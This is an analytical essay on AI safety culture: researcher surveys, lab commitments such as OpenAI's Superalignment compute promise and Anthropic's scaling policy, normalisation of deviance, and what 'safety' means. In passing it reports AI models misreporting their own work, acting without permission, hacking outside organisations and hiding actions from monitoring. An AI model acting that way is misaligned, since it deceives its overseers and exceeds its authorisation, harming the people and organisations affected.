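A survey from the same summer gives some support to both sides. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys that AI Impacts ran in 2022 and 2023 among researchers who had published at leading venues. In 2022, 48 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more, so Bensinger was right that many researchers had worries they rarely voiced. But 59 per cent of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so a worried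 researcher who expected a cool reception may have judged her colleagues correctly. On the extinction questions, respondents gave their own estimates and did not guess their colleagues' answers, so the results can't show how much pluralistic ignorance there was.

### One sentence in 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks.

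The Center explained above the text that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and create common knowledge of how many experts shared those concerns. So the statement was deliberate window pushing, and it addressed the problem Bensinger had described by letting signatories share the risk that a blunt speaker takes alone. Because they endorsed only one sentence, they avoided disagreeing about how likely extinction was, when it might happen, or what anyone should do about it. That brevity probably attracted more signatories but weakened the commitment, since an executive could sign and carry on building AI.

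Outside the field, a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters two months later found that 70 per cent agreed with the sentence. In a 2024 survey answered by 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40 per cent agreed.

### What safety specialists hoped to spread

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024, reports interviews with 17 safety specialists conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to imagine that the safety community had prevented a catastrophe and to explain how. Eight mentioned technical solutions, seven mentioned regulation, and six mentioned the spread of a safety mindset and safety tools among AI developers.

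Three of those six stressed culture. Noah Siegel expected developers to treat AI like early aircraft, which crashed and did damage but seemed worth it. People who reason like that ignore warnings, and Siegel and others thought developers can't rely on trial and error with AI, because one mistake with the first AGI could be a global disaster. They preferred the model of the nuclear industry, where a process determines whether a reactor is safe to run. Two respondents thought the way to persuade developers was to show them what models can do and how fast they are improving.

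Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and the interviewer, who chose them for variety, seniority and ease of contact, did not claim that they did. All of them already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Several criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to interview. Six respondents valued a safety culture, and the other 11 may have too, because the interviewer did not ask everyone about every topic. The six responses show that the aim was common among specialists, but not whether they achieved it.

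They disagreed about how blunt advocates should be. Four complained that some advocates put people off with extreme or weird views, citing Yudkowsky's certainty of doom and PauseAI's protests. Krueger thought the community was too timid, and that a phrase like "AI might take over" gets attention and states the concern clearly.

### What researchers say in surveys

For the newest and smallest survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people in the first nine days of October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to AI papers. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the survey by Playtech, almost 40 per cent wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reported that more than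 half favoured slowing or stopping it. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

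O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, drew on 4,260 responses collected in June and July 2024. When they asked an open question about what one thing most worried respondents about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. Most respondents (87 per cent) thought AI's benefits at least matched its risks.

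This is compatible with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, because the questions measure different things. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance may well worry most about misinformation, which she can already see. The 3 per cent figure may be the better guide to the profession's norms, since it suggests what researchers talk about when they choose the topic themselves.

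O'Donovan and colleagues make a stronger criticism. They say that requests for a probability treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide how uncertain and divided they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* likewise blames the framing of the questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them mainly against the suspicion that worried people were likelier to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, and the median was still 5 per cent among people who had given the subject little or no thought. She also points out that the rival survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for hers. (O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, which matches the number of people who started their questionnaire.)

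Grace's reply deals well with who took part, but less well with the framing. A respondent who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines, and who writes "5 per cent" because the form requires a number, may mean only that she can't rule the outcome out. Grace and colleagues themselves mention a 2022 exercise in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI specialists put it at 3 per cent.

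Question framing matters less for measuring change if the wording stays the same, and AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical since 2016. Its 2024 results were still unpublished in October 2025. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models one of the extinction questions and still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

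### ChatGPT or the advocates?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third of the surveys that Grace and colleagues compare:

| Researchers' answers | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
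| Year by which machines have an even chance of being able to outperform people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The share of respondents who thought safety research deserved more priority rose by 19 points before ChatGPT and by two points after it. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016, but sampling error alone is unlikely to produce a 19-point rise. If anything, the figures understate the change, because the field grew in the meantime, and people who were satisfied with a given amount of safety research should have become less likely to say it deserved more priority than it currently had.

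In the year ChatGPT was released, the date researchers forecast for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year in the previous six. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent, though the 2023 survey also covered more conferences.

Advocates can't take credit for all of the earlier rise. It coincided with the open letter's grants, "Concrete Problems" and the impact statements, but also with rapid progress in AI, including language models that wrote fluent text well before ChatGPT. Nobody has a comparison group of researchers who saw the systems but not the advocacy.

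These answers were also confidential, so they measure what researchers thought, not what they were willing to say publicly. The timing of public statements favours ChatGPT as the explanation for why researchers began to speak openly. The heads of the three leading labs signed a statement that used the word "extinction" six months after its release, and Bengio has attributed his alarm to the speed of progress. In a talk quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now be a few years away. Because everyone was discussing ChatGPT, it would also have seemed less odd to bring up AI's future in casual conversation, even for someone whose opinion had not changed.

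AI systems probably determined when researchers began to speak openly, while earlier advocacy influenced what they said. By 2023, a newly worried professor could find a list of research problems, a source of grants and a statement to sign. Without these, she might still have been worried, but she would have had fewer ways to act on it.

### A community apart

Several safety specialists think their own community delayed this acceptance. In the 17 interviews, the most common complaint, made by nine people, was that the community had relied too much on long theoretical arguments with little connection to experiments. Eight called it too insular. Two of them regretted that it had dismissed researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and often want the same measures, such as independent audits. Two wanted closer ties to academia, and two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)",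 a person's estimated probability of catastrophe. Holly Elmore suspected that the insularity was intentional, and that some people wanted to work only with those who already thought like them.

Transformer reports that many safety researchers publish on LessWrong, an online forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where professional work on alignment is not enough for membership and applicants must win the trust of existing members. Much of their funding comes from a few donors linked to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving, also funds Transformer. Funders, lab employees and nonprofit researchers in the San Francisco area are often friends, housemates or couples. Krueger once asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that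 they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. He has warned that established academics who visit LessWrong may conclude that its members are ignorant and overconfident.

A related complaint concerns the standard of evidence. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie argues that this matters more in safety than elsewhere, because safety researchers have to show that something will not happen, and a rare failure could be catastrophic. The pilot was tiny, Navaie alone coded the papers, and the sample included no ordinary machine-learning papers, so it can't show that alignment research is less rigorous than the work of the machine-learning researchers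 who looked down on it.

The community has a defence against both criticisms. Evan Hubinger pointed out in his interview that there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did its most theoretical work. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for work on the newest models.

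Whether insularity actually slowed acceptance is hard to establish. The evidence comes from the recollections of people who were there, and dismissal may have caused the insularity, since researchers whom academics dismissed as fringe had good reason to build their own forums and find their own donors. The safety community has remained separate even though academics now take its subject seriously. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to the field, have risen about twentyfold in three years. But when 59 leading figures in the safety community answered a survey in February 2026, their median estimate of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power by 2100 was 25 per cent, five times the typical machine-learning researcher's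 estimate in 2023.

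## When caring about safety is required and when it is only said

The heads of the three leading labs gave up very little when they signed a one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. The norm about priority concerns what happens when safety does require giving something up. Inside a company, it has two parts. The first is how much delay, capability or revenue the company will accept losing for a given reduction in risk. The second is an expectation among staff that people will accept those losses, along with some disapproval of anyone who doesn't. If the company will give up almost nothing, "safety first" is a slogan. If it will give up a lot only because the chief executive happens to care, its caution depends on her rather than on a norm, and may end when she leaves.

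An observer can't tell how much a company would give up for safety when the safe choice is also the profitable one. A company that stops its chatbot from insulting customers would probably have done so even if it didn't care about safety. Observers learn more from cases where a safety team wants something that a product team would have to give up.

| What safety competes for | Sign of a working norm | Sign of a slogan |
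|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The safety team gets its share in a month when product teams are short of chips | Executives announce a share without a schedule or a total |
| Launch dates | A release slips because a safety test is unfinished or went badly | Releases slip only for reasons that would have delayed them anyway |
| Promotions | People who held up a launch advance as fast as people who shipped one | Managers praise them in public and pass them over |
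| The power to say no | Someone outside the product team can stop a release, and sometimes does | The executive who wants the launch can overrule the objection |

Each test can mislead. A veto that nobody has used in three years may mean that product teams no longer propose unsafe launches, or that its holder doesn't dare to use it. Promotions are the hardest to judge from outside, because companies don't announce whom they passed over or why. But they may matter most to the staff, because an engineer who sees a colleague lose her team after holding up a launch learns that doing the same could hurt his own career.

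### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to use over the four years. Labs are always short of computing power, so this was a far stronger commitment than a statement of values.

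The promise was also vague. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing power when it makes such a promise, so it owes the team 20 units over four years. It could keep its word by handing over 5 units a year, or 1 a year for three years and 17 in the last. If the company's total has grown to 500 units after two years, a team receiving 5 units a year is getting 1 per cent of it.

Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had not kept the promise. The company's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget had never come close to 20 per cent. The amount it did receive has not become public.

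Leike resigned that month. He wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, OpenAI dissolved the team, and Leike went to Anthropic. His account agrees with Fortune's, but the two may not be independent, since some of Fortune's sources could have been his colleagues.

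This could have happened even if OpenAI's leaders still cared about safety. The AI newsletter Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, written that autumn, blamed the cost of building the next generation of models. It argued that a research lab could give a fifth of its computing power to safety, but a company that needed about $100 billion had to look normal to investors. The essay predicted that Anthropic would eventually face the same pressure. If the essay is right, an advocate could persuade all her colleagues and still lose the computing power, because the people who allocate it answer to investors. But if a company drops a commitment as soon as capital becomes expensive, the commitment may never have required it to give up much.

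### Delays, and who can check them

OpenAI handled a launch better two years later, in September 2026, when it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT within weeks. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers at the company had found the model worse than its predecessor in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks alone, so OpenAI gave up something it could have sold. Zeff called it a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

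A model that misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a risky one, so the case is not a pure test. The high standard also seems to apply mainly to models released to customers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe everywhere but had "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). Many of that year's known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI had never planned to release.

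Anthropic has a longer record of delays. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that it had held back the first version of its model Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes several measures he announced on 30 November 2026. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, and used the time to shift technical staff to safety and security. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

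The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin in January, and Anthropic decides for itself when the extra work is good enough. Anthropic had released new versions of its leading models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

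The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was real. In October, Anthropic had told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month, and listed the delay among the risks to its business. Investors can sue over a false statement in such a filing, which they can't do over an essay about values.

Amodei described the six-week delay as a proactive step and said no particular danger had prompted it. No rule required it either. A delay that the chief executive chooses ranks lower on the scale from unsayable to required than one that a safety officer could impose on him.

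Outside inspectors could make such claims easier to check. In September, Amodei (2026) promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic, whatever its rivals did. Actual limits on the pace of development would have to wait until companies and governments agreed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) endorsed his position within nine hours. Sam Altman also said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

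OpenAI made the same promise about evaluators. By late November, the blogger thezvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the promise had not been fully kept, because the labs had let evaluators in but withheld some access to protect their intellectual property. Even with full access, evaluators in Amodei's plan would verify and report, but he did not propose letting them stop a launch.

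### Promises that became weaker

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known attempt to turn caution into a rule. The original text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Version 3 dropped the requirement in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors raced ahead, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*.

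Anthropic argued that if only the careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the newest models. Whether this is right depends on what a pause by one company would change. It would gain little if rivals would reach the same capabilities a few months later anyway, but it could gain a lot if they would feel pressure to pause too, or if the paused model is itself the main danger. The argument also has an implication that Anthropic doesn't seem to accept, since it would count against the delays the company chose later that year.

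Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks hard commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked the company for saying openly that it would not keep its promises, but argued that people had relied on them and that breaking them made the company harder to trust in future. His follow-up describes their replacements: a risk report every three to six months, a safety roadmap, and points at which the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and a separate trust can each veto a big advance in capability. Anthropic can change all of this at any time, so he calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

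The revision left employees who wanted a pause to make the case for it. In 2025, an engineer who thought safeguards had fallen behind could point to the policy and ask why training was continuing. A year later, she had to persuade people that a pause was a good idea.

Other companies loosened their wording with less explanation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of AI companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's policy had defined one danger level as AI that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research. The next version referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress from historical rates. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with an unspecified "appropriate governance function".

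In a February 2025 draft policy, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, from August, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers access to certain material. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, despite having committed to sharing such results. Grok 4's scores on hacking tests were above the danger thresholds in the draft, and the final version contained no such thresholds.

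Some policies also tie a company's caution to that of its rivals. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the commitment may not apply if a competitor already offers a similar model. Google DeepMind's revised policy lets the company consider how much risk a model adds beyond that from models competitors have already released, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies contained similar clauses. If three labs each allow themselves to be slightly less careful than the least careful of the others, they can keep relaxing their safeguards in small steps without breaking their rules. When one relaxes a safeguard, a second may do the same, and then the first may relax again.

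### How exceptions become the standard

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process inside a single organisation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights, but they and their managers took each safe return as evidence that the damage was tolerable, and what had begun as a departure from the design became the new standard.

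The reasoning is tempting because safe flights are some evidence of safety, though not very strong evidence. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. If every flight had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 38 per cent of the time (0.96 to the power of 24).

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued for waiting because the forecast was below freezing. Managers overruled them. Engineers had previously needed to show that a flight was safe, but now those who wanted to wait had to prove that it was unsafe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found competent people who followed their procedures and sincerely believed the launch was safe, rather than people who had knowingly risked seven lives to keep to a schedule.

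Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the same thing is happening at AI labs. They identify four mechanisms:

- Pressure to ship makes safety work look like an obstacle, so people who want to wait have to justify themselves.
- A run of releases without a catastrophe becomes the argument for the next, more capable release.
- Safety researchers, product staff and executives work in separate groups, so a warning may never reach the person who decides.
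- Oversight loses its independence, because labs write, test and enforce their own safety policies.

They compare the last to the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had one crash in 2018 and another in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator. When the regulator's engineers raised concerns about the process, their managers overruled them.

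Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly. These cases can show how drift works, but not how often it ends badly, because a company that made the same small exceptions and then corrected itself would not be among them. Unlike NASA's staff in 1986, many people at AI labs have thought about this kind of failure for years. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness doesn't help if the organisation's structure stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

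It does propose a way to tell drift from learning. If a company is learning, its policies should change when it discovers something about safety, whereas if it is drifting, they should loosen when competition gets tougher. Anthropic's record in 2026 fits neither pattern cleanly. Kaplan explained the February change by pointing to competitors, which looks like drift. He had little reason to invent that motive, since a scientific one would have sounded better. But Anthropic also said that its policy had failed to produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, which is a lesson about safety. The stricter measures in November followed a summer in which AI models from several companies hacked outside organisations. When a company changes a policy without explanation, the test has to rely on dates, and rivals release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a release.

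### Leaders and bad news

The term "safety culture" spread after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, when international nuclear experts used it in their report on the accident. It refers to the shared habits and beliefs that determine whether safety problems get the attention they deserve, especially when that is inconvenient. People who study it often focus on how leaders behave and what happens to people who bring bad news.

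Employees learn what matters from what their leaders ask about, pay for and get angry about. If a chief executive praises caution at the annual meeting but asks about the launch date every Monday, her staff will prioritize the launch date. Executives can therefore strengthen or weaken the norm far more than an ordinary employee can.

Reporting without punishment matters because the person who knows most about a near miss is often the person who caused it. If she expects to lose her job for reporting it, she has good reason to keep quiet, and the organisation learns about the problem only when it happens again and does harm. American aviation has long had a confidential system through which pilots and others can report mistakes, including their own, with some protection from penalties. Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Such systems usually don't protect deliberate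 or reckless acts, so people can still be held accountable for those.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, find the opposite habits widespread in information technology: "no bad news" cultures, constant rush work and weak internal controls. They recommend giving safety staff senior positions and rewarding "curmudgeons", the colleagues who always find something wrong. They dismiss existential risk from AI as a distraction, so they would disagree with many safety advocates at the labs about what the danger is, but their recommendations about organisations are much the same.

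AI companies varied in how openly they handled bad news about the 2026 incidents. Nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reported finding three intrusions by Claude in a review of 141,000 of its own test runs. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Altman admitted that OpenAI had disclosed incidents more slowly than it would have liked. However, staff at all these companies may have raised the alarm internally long before their employers did so publicly.

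### Grading culture from documents

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to rate culture directly by scoring the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria from 0 to 100 per cent. They used practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power as the standard. The median company scored 18 per cent overall. Anthropic came first with 34, ahead of OpenAI with 33. Among the other leading developers, Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16.

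Three of the criteria concern culture. One, "tone from the top", measures whether leaders commit themselves to managing risk. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent, while Meta and Google DeepMind each scored 10 per cent. Another, "risk culture", covers habits such as training and safety drills, and eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for describing how its engineers build attention to risk into their daily work.

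On "speak-up culture", Anthropic scored 90 per cent. Its policy let staff report violations anonymously and take complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to the board. The policy also included a promise to protect staff from retaliation and limits on non-disparagement agreements. xAI scored 75 per cent for its promises to protect whistleblowers. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it had a whistleblowing policy but its safety framework contained no promise to protect people who used it.

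xAI's scores show how little such documents can reveal. It earned its 50 per cent for tone partly with a sentence stating that it "seriously considers safety and security", and its 50 for risk culture partly by saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI. This is the company that released Grok 4 without the model card. On the measures it would actually take to reduce risk, it scored 5 per cent, the lowest of the 12.

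Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may do more than it writes down, perhaps because detailed promises create legal liability, or less. They checked whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was any good. They also point out that public ratings may cause safetywashing (presenting a company as safer than it is) by encouraging companies to make strong commitments for the sake of their reputation. SaferAI had itself helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

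Companies can also drop written promises quickly. The study assessed Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, including its commitment to pause, for which Anthropic tied for the highest score. Anthropic dropped that commitment after the scoring, while the researchers were still writing up the results.

Company documents are some evidence of whether caring about safety is required. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, and employees can quote a written rule to their managers. But how a company treated the last five people who objected to a launch is better evidence of whether it protects dissenters than a promise not to retaliate.

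### Whether anyone can install a culture

Some sociologists think the project rests on a mistake. Susan Silbey argued in 2009 that managers can't use culture as a tool for preventing accidents, because it emerges from everything people in an organisation do, including their conflicts. An executive's order to improve safety culture may produce only a training course and some posters. Silbey also argued that talk of safety culture tends to direct attention to the attitudes of junior staff and away from who has power over them.

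The objection also applies to window pushing. An advocate may hope to change what her colleagues find acceptable, but she can't control that directly. If an engineer keeps quiet because her director wants the launch, a campaign to make engineers braver targets the wrong person.

The usual reply is that people can change the conditions from which a culture grows. Kroll and colleagues say that incentives shape culture, often by pulling effort away from safety and towards new features. Barkett and colleagues note that in all three disasters they study, people raised concerns through the proper channels and their superiors followed procedure in overruling them. They therefore want safety staff to report to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship, with the authority to stop a release. They would also require managers to answer safety objections in writing. Finally,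 they would have companies release models in stages, moving to the next stage only on positive evidence of safety, so that the burden of proof falls on the people who want to go faster.

Competition for staff is another such condition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Still, a rival that loses several good researchers has a reason to change, regardless of anyone's attitude to risk.

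Structures can fail as well. Boeing's certification arrangement did, and OpenAI's leaders can bypass the company's Safety Advisory Group. Still, a structure gives advocates something specific to ask for. Suppose a lab requires managers to answer every safety objection in writing. The first engineer to file one may look like a troublemaker, but by the twentieth, objecting has become normal procedure. Or managers may learn to refuse every objection politely, and the rule becomes what Kroll and colleagues call symbolic compliance.

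## What counts as safety

If a company requires managers to answer every safety objection in writing, someone has to decide which objections are about safety. The company can follow this rule and still leave a concern unanswered by classifying it as something else. An engineer who reports that a model has begun hiding its actions from monitoring software may hear that this is a research question. A colleague who finds that the same model gives women worse medical advice may hear that the fairness team handles that.

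### Six kinds of work under one name

People in and around AI companies use "safety" for at least six kinds of work.

| What people want to prevent | An example of the work |
|---|---|
| Loss of control, or extinction | Testing whether a model will switch off its own monitoring to finish a task |
| Misuse | Measuring how much a model helps an untrained person make a biological weapon |
| Harmful or embarrassing output (product safety) | Stopping a chatbot from writing sexual stories about children |
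| Unfairness | Checking whether a model rates identical job applications differently when the name changes |
| Attack or theft (security) | Keeping intruders from copying a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned |
| Failure at ordinary tasks (reliability) | Counting how often a model invents court cases when a lawyer asks for precedents |

Some tasks belong in several rows. A filter that catches trick prompts protects the company's reputation and makes the model harder to misuse. But progress in one row can create a problem in another. If a model gets better at finishing long tasks alone, the people who measure reliability will report progress, while someone worried about losing control may see more risk because the model needs people less.

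Safety and security are also easy to confuse. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) quotes earlier researchers who define security as protection from deliberate threats and safety as protection from situations that are likely to cause harm. A lab could guard its model weights perfectly and still sell a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt himself.

### What the definition pays for

Suppose a lab has 100 people in its safety division. Sixty build filters for the chatbot, 25 train it to follow instructions, and 15 study how to keep control of much more capable systems. The chief executive can truthfully tell a reporter that 100 people work on safety, though someone who counts only work on loss of control would count 15. If the lab then hires 20 more people to build filters, the division grows by a fifth, but the share working on control falls from 15 to 12.5 per cent.

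OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power looked so strong partly because it named a particular team with a particular problem. If OpenAI had promised the computing power to "safety" instead, it could have counted the chips it used to filter ChatGPT's answers toward the promise.

Job titles can mislead in the same way. Much of the recent evidence comes from *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), a history of the field by Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and from the long argument it started. Ngo recalls that Shane Legg, a DeepMind cofounder, set up one team to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence and another to build it. Some staff called the second the "danger team". Sam Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in reply that companies can often move people who don't especially care about safety onto alignment work that improves a product.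 An advocate who takes such a job may have "alignment" in her title and still add little, because the company would have filled the post anyway.

Changing what researchers get credit for is harder than redirecting a budget. Jan Kulveit, of a small alignment research group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 his group had noticed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts. The group published none of them. Kulveit said that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thinks the group's members might have become richer and better known if it had published. Instead, it had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has since grown. Ngo would like the field to reward such restraint, but another reader pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something.

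### Widening, narrowing and substituting

Advocates and companies can change the meaning of "safety" in three ways. They can widen it by adding a problem to those it already covers, narrow it by dropping a problem, or substitute by applying the same word to different work.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, described a case of widening. From 2018, the staff coached researchers who might be asked about existential risk to call such talk science-fiction alarmism, say that the company's AI would be safe by design, and move on to health or the climate. After colleagues lobbied for months, the company did less to discourage people from acknowledging the risk in public, and its safety team could publish more. The resistance had come from people in the middle layers of the organisation, who controlled what staff said in public and did not realise that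 very capable AI might be near.

This was an internal campaign to shift the Overton window, but the account is one person's recollection. The same person says things kept improving as the Overton window shifted outside the company and supporting safety work began to bring status, so the campaign doesn't explain all of the improvement.

Governments took a narrower view of AI safety at their Paris summit in February 2025. The first international summit on AI, held in Britain in 2023, had "safety" in its name, which the Paris summit replaced with "action". Signatories to the Paris statement praised the earlier work on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to the integrity of information.

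Substitution is harder to spot because nobody announces it. A lab might create an alignment team to study whether future models could deceive their developers. Two years later, the team might have the same name and twice the staff but be training the chatbot not to flatter customers. Each step in that change may have been sensible. A new employee will learn more by asking who still works on deception than by asking how many people work on alignment.

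### Ngo's argument

Ngo thinks a substitution of this kind happened at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. His argument has three premises:

1. Researchers who called their work alignment did much of the work that turned language models into useful assistants.
2. Training assistants to be "helpful" merged alignment with capabilities research, and training them to be "harmless" merged it with product safety.
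3. The arguments people used to justify this were loose enough to justify almost anything.

He concludes that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is robustly good for the world, and that people should stop rallying behind the term. He considers "AI safety" an even worse term, useful mainly as the name of a social group. He argues that people who set out to do one thing and did nearly the opposite should not be trusted with power until they have explained what happened, though he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad overall.

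### Who built the assistants

The central technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first model so its answers score highly. The researchers who developed RLHF for language models meant it as a step towards scalable oversight, the supervision of systems that know more than their supervisors.

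At OpenAI, their work led to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that followed instructions. Another team, under John Schulman, built WebGPT, which could search the internet. As Ngo remembers it, the argument for treating WebGPT as alignment work was that a model that can look things up will be more honest. This argument persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. ChatGPT seems to have inherited much of WebGPT's code, and someone who was on the team at about that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

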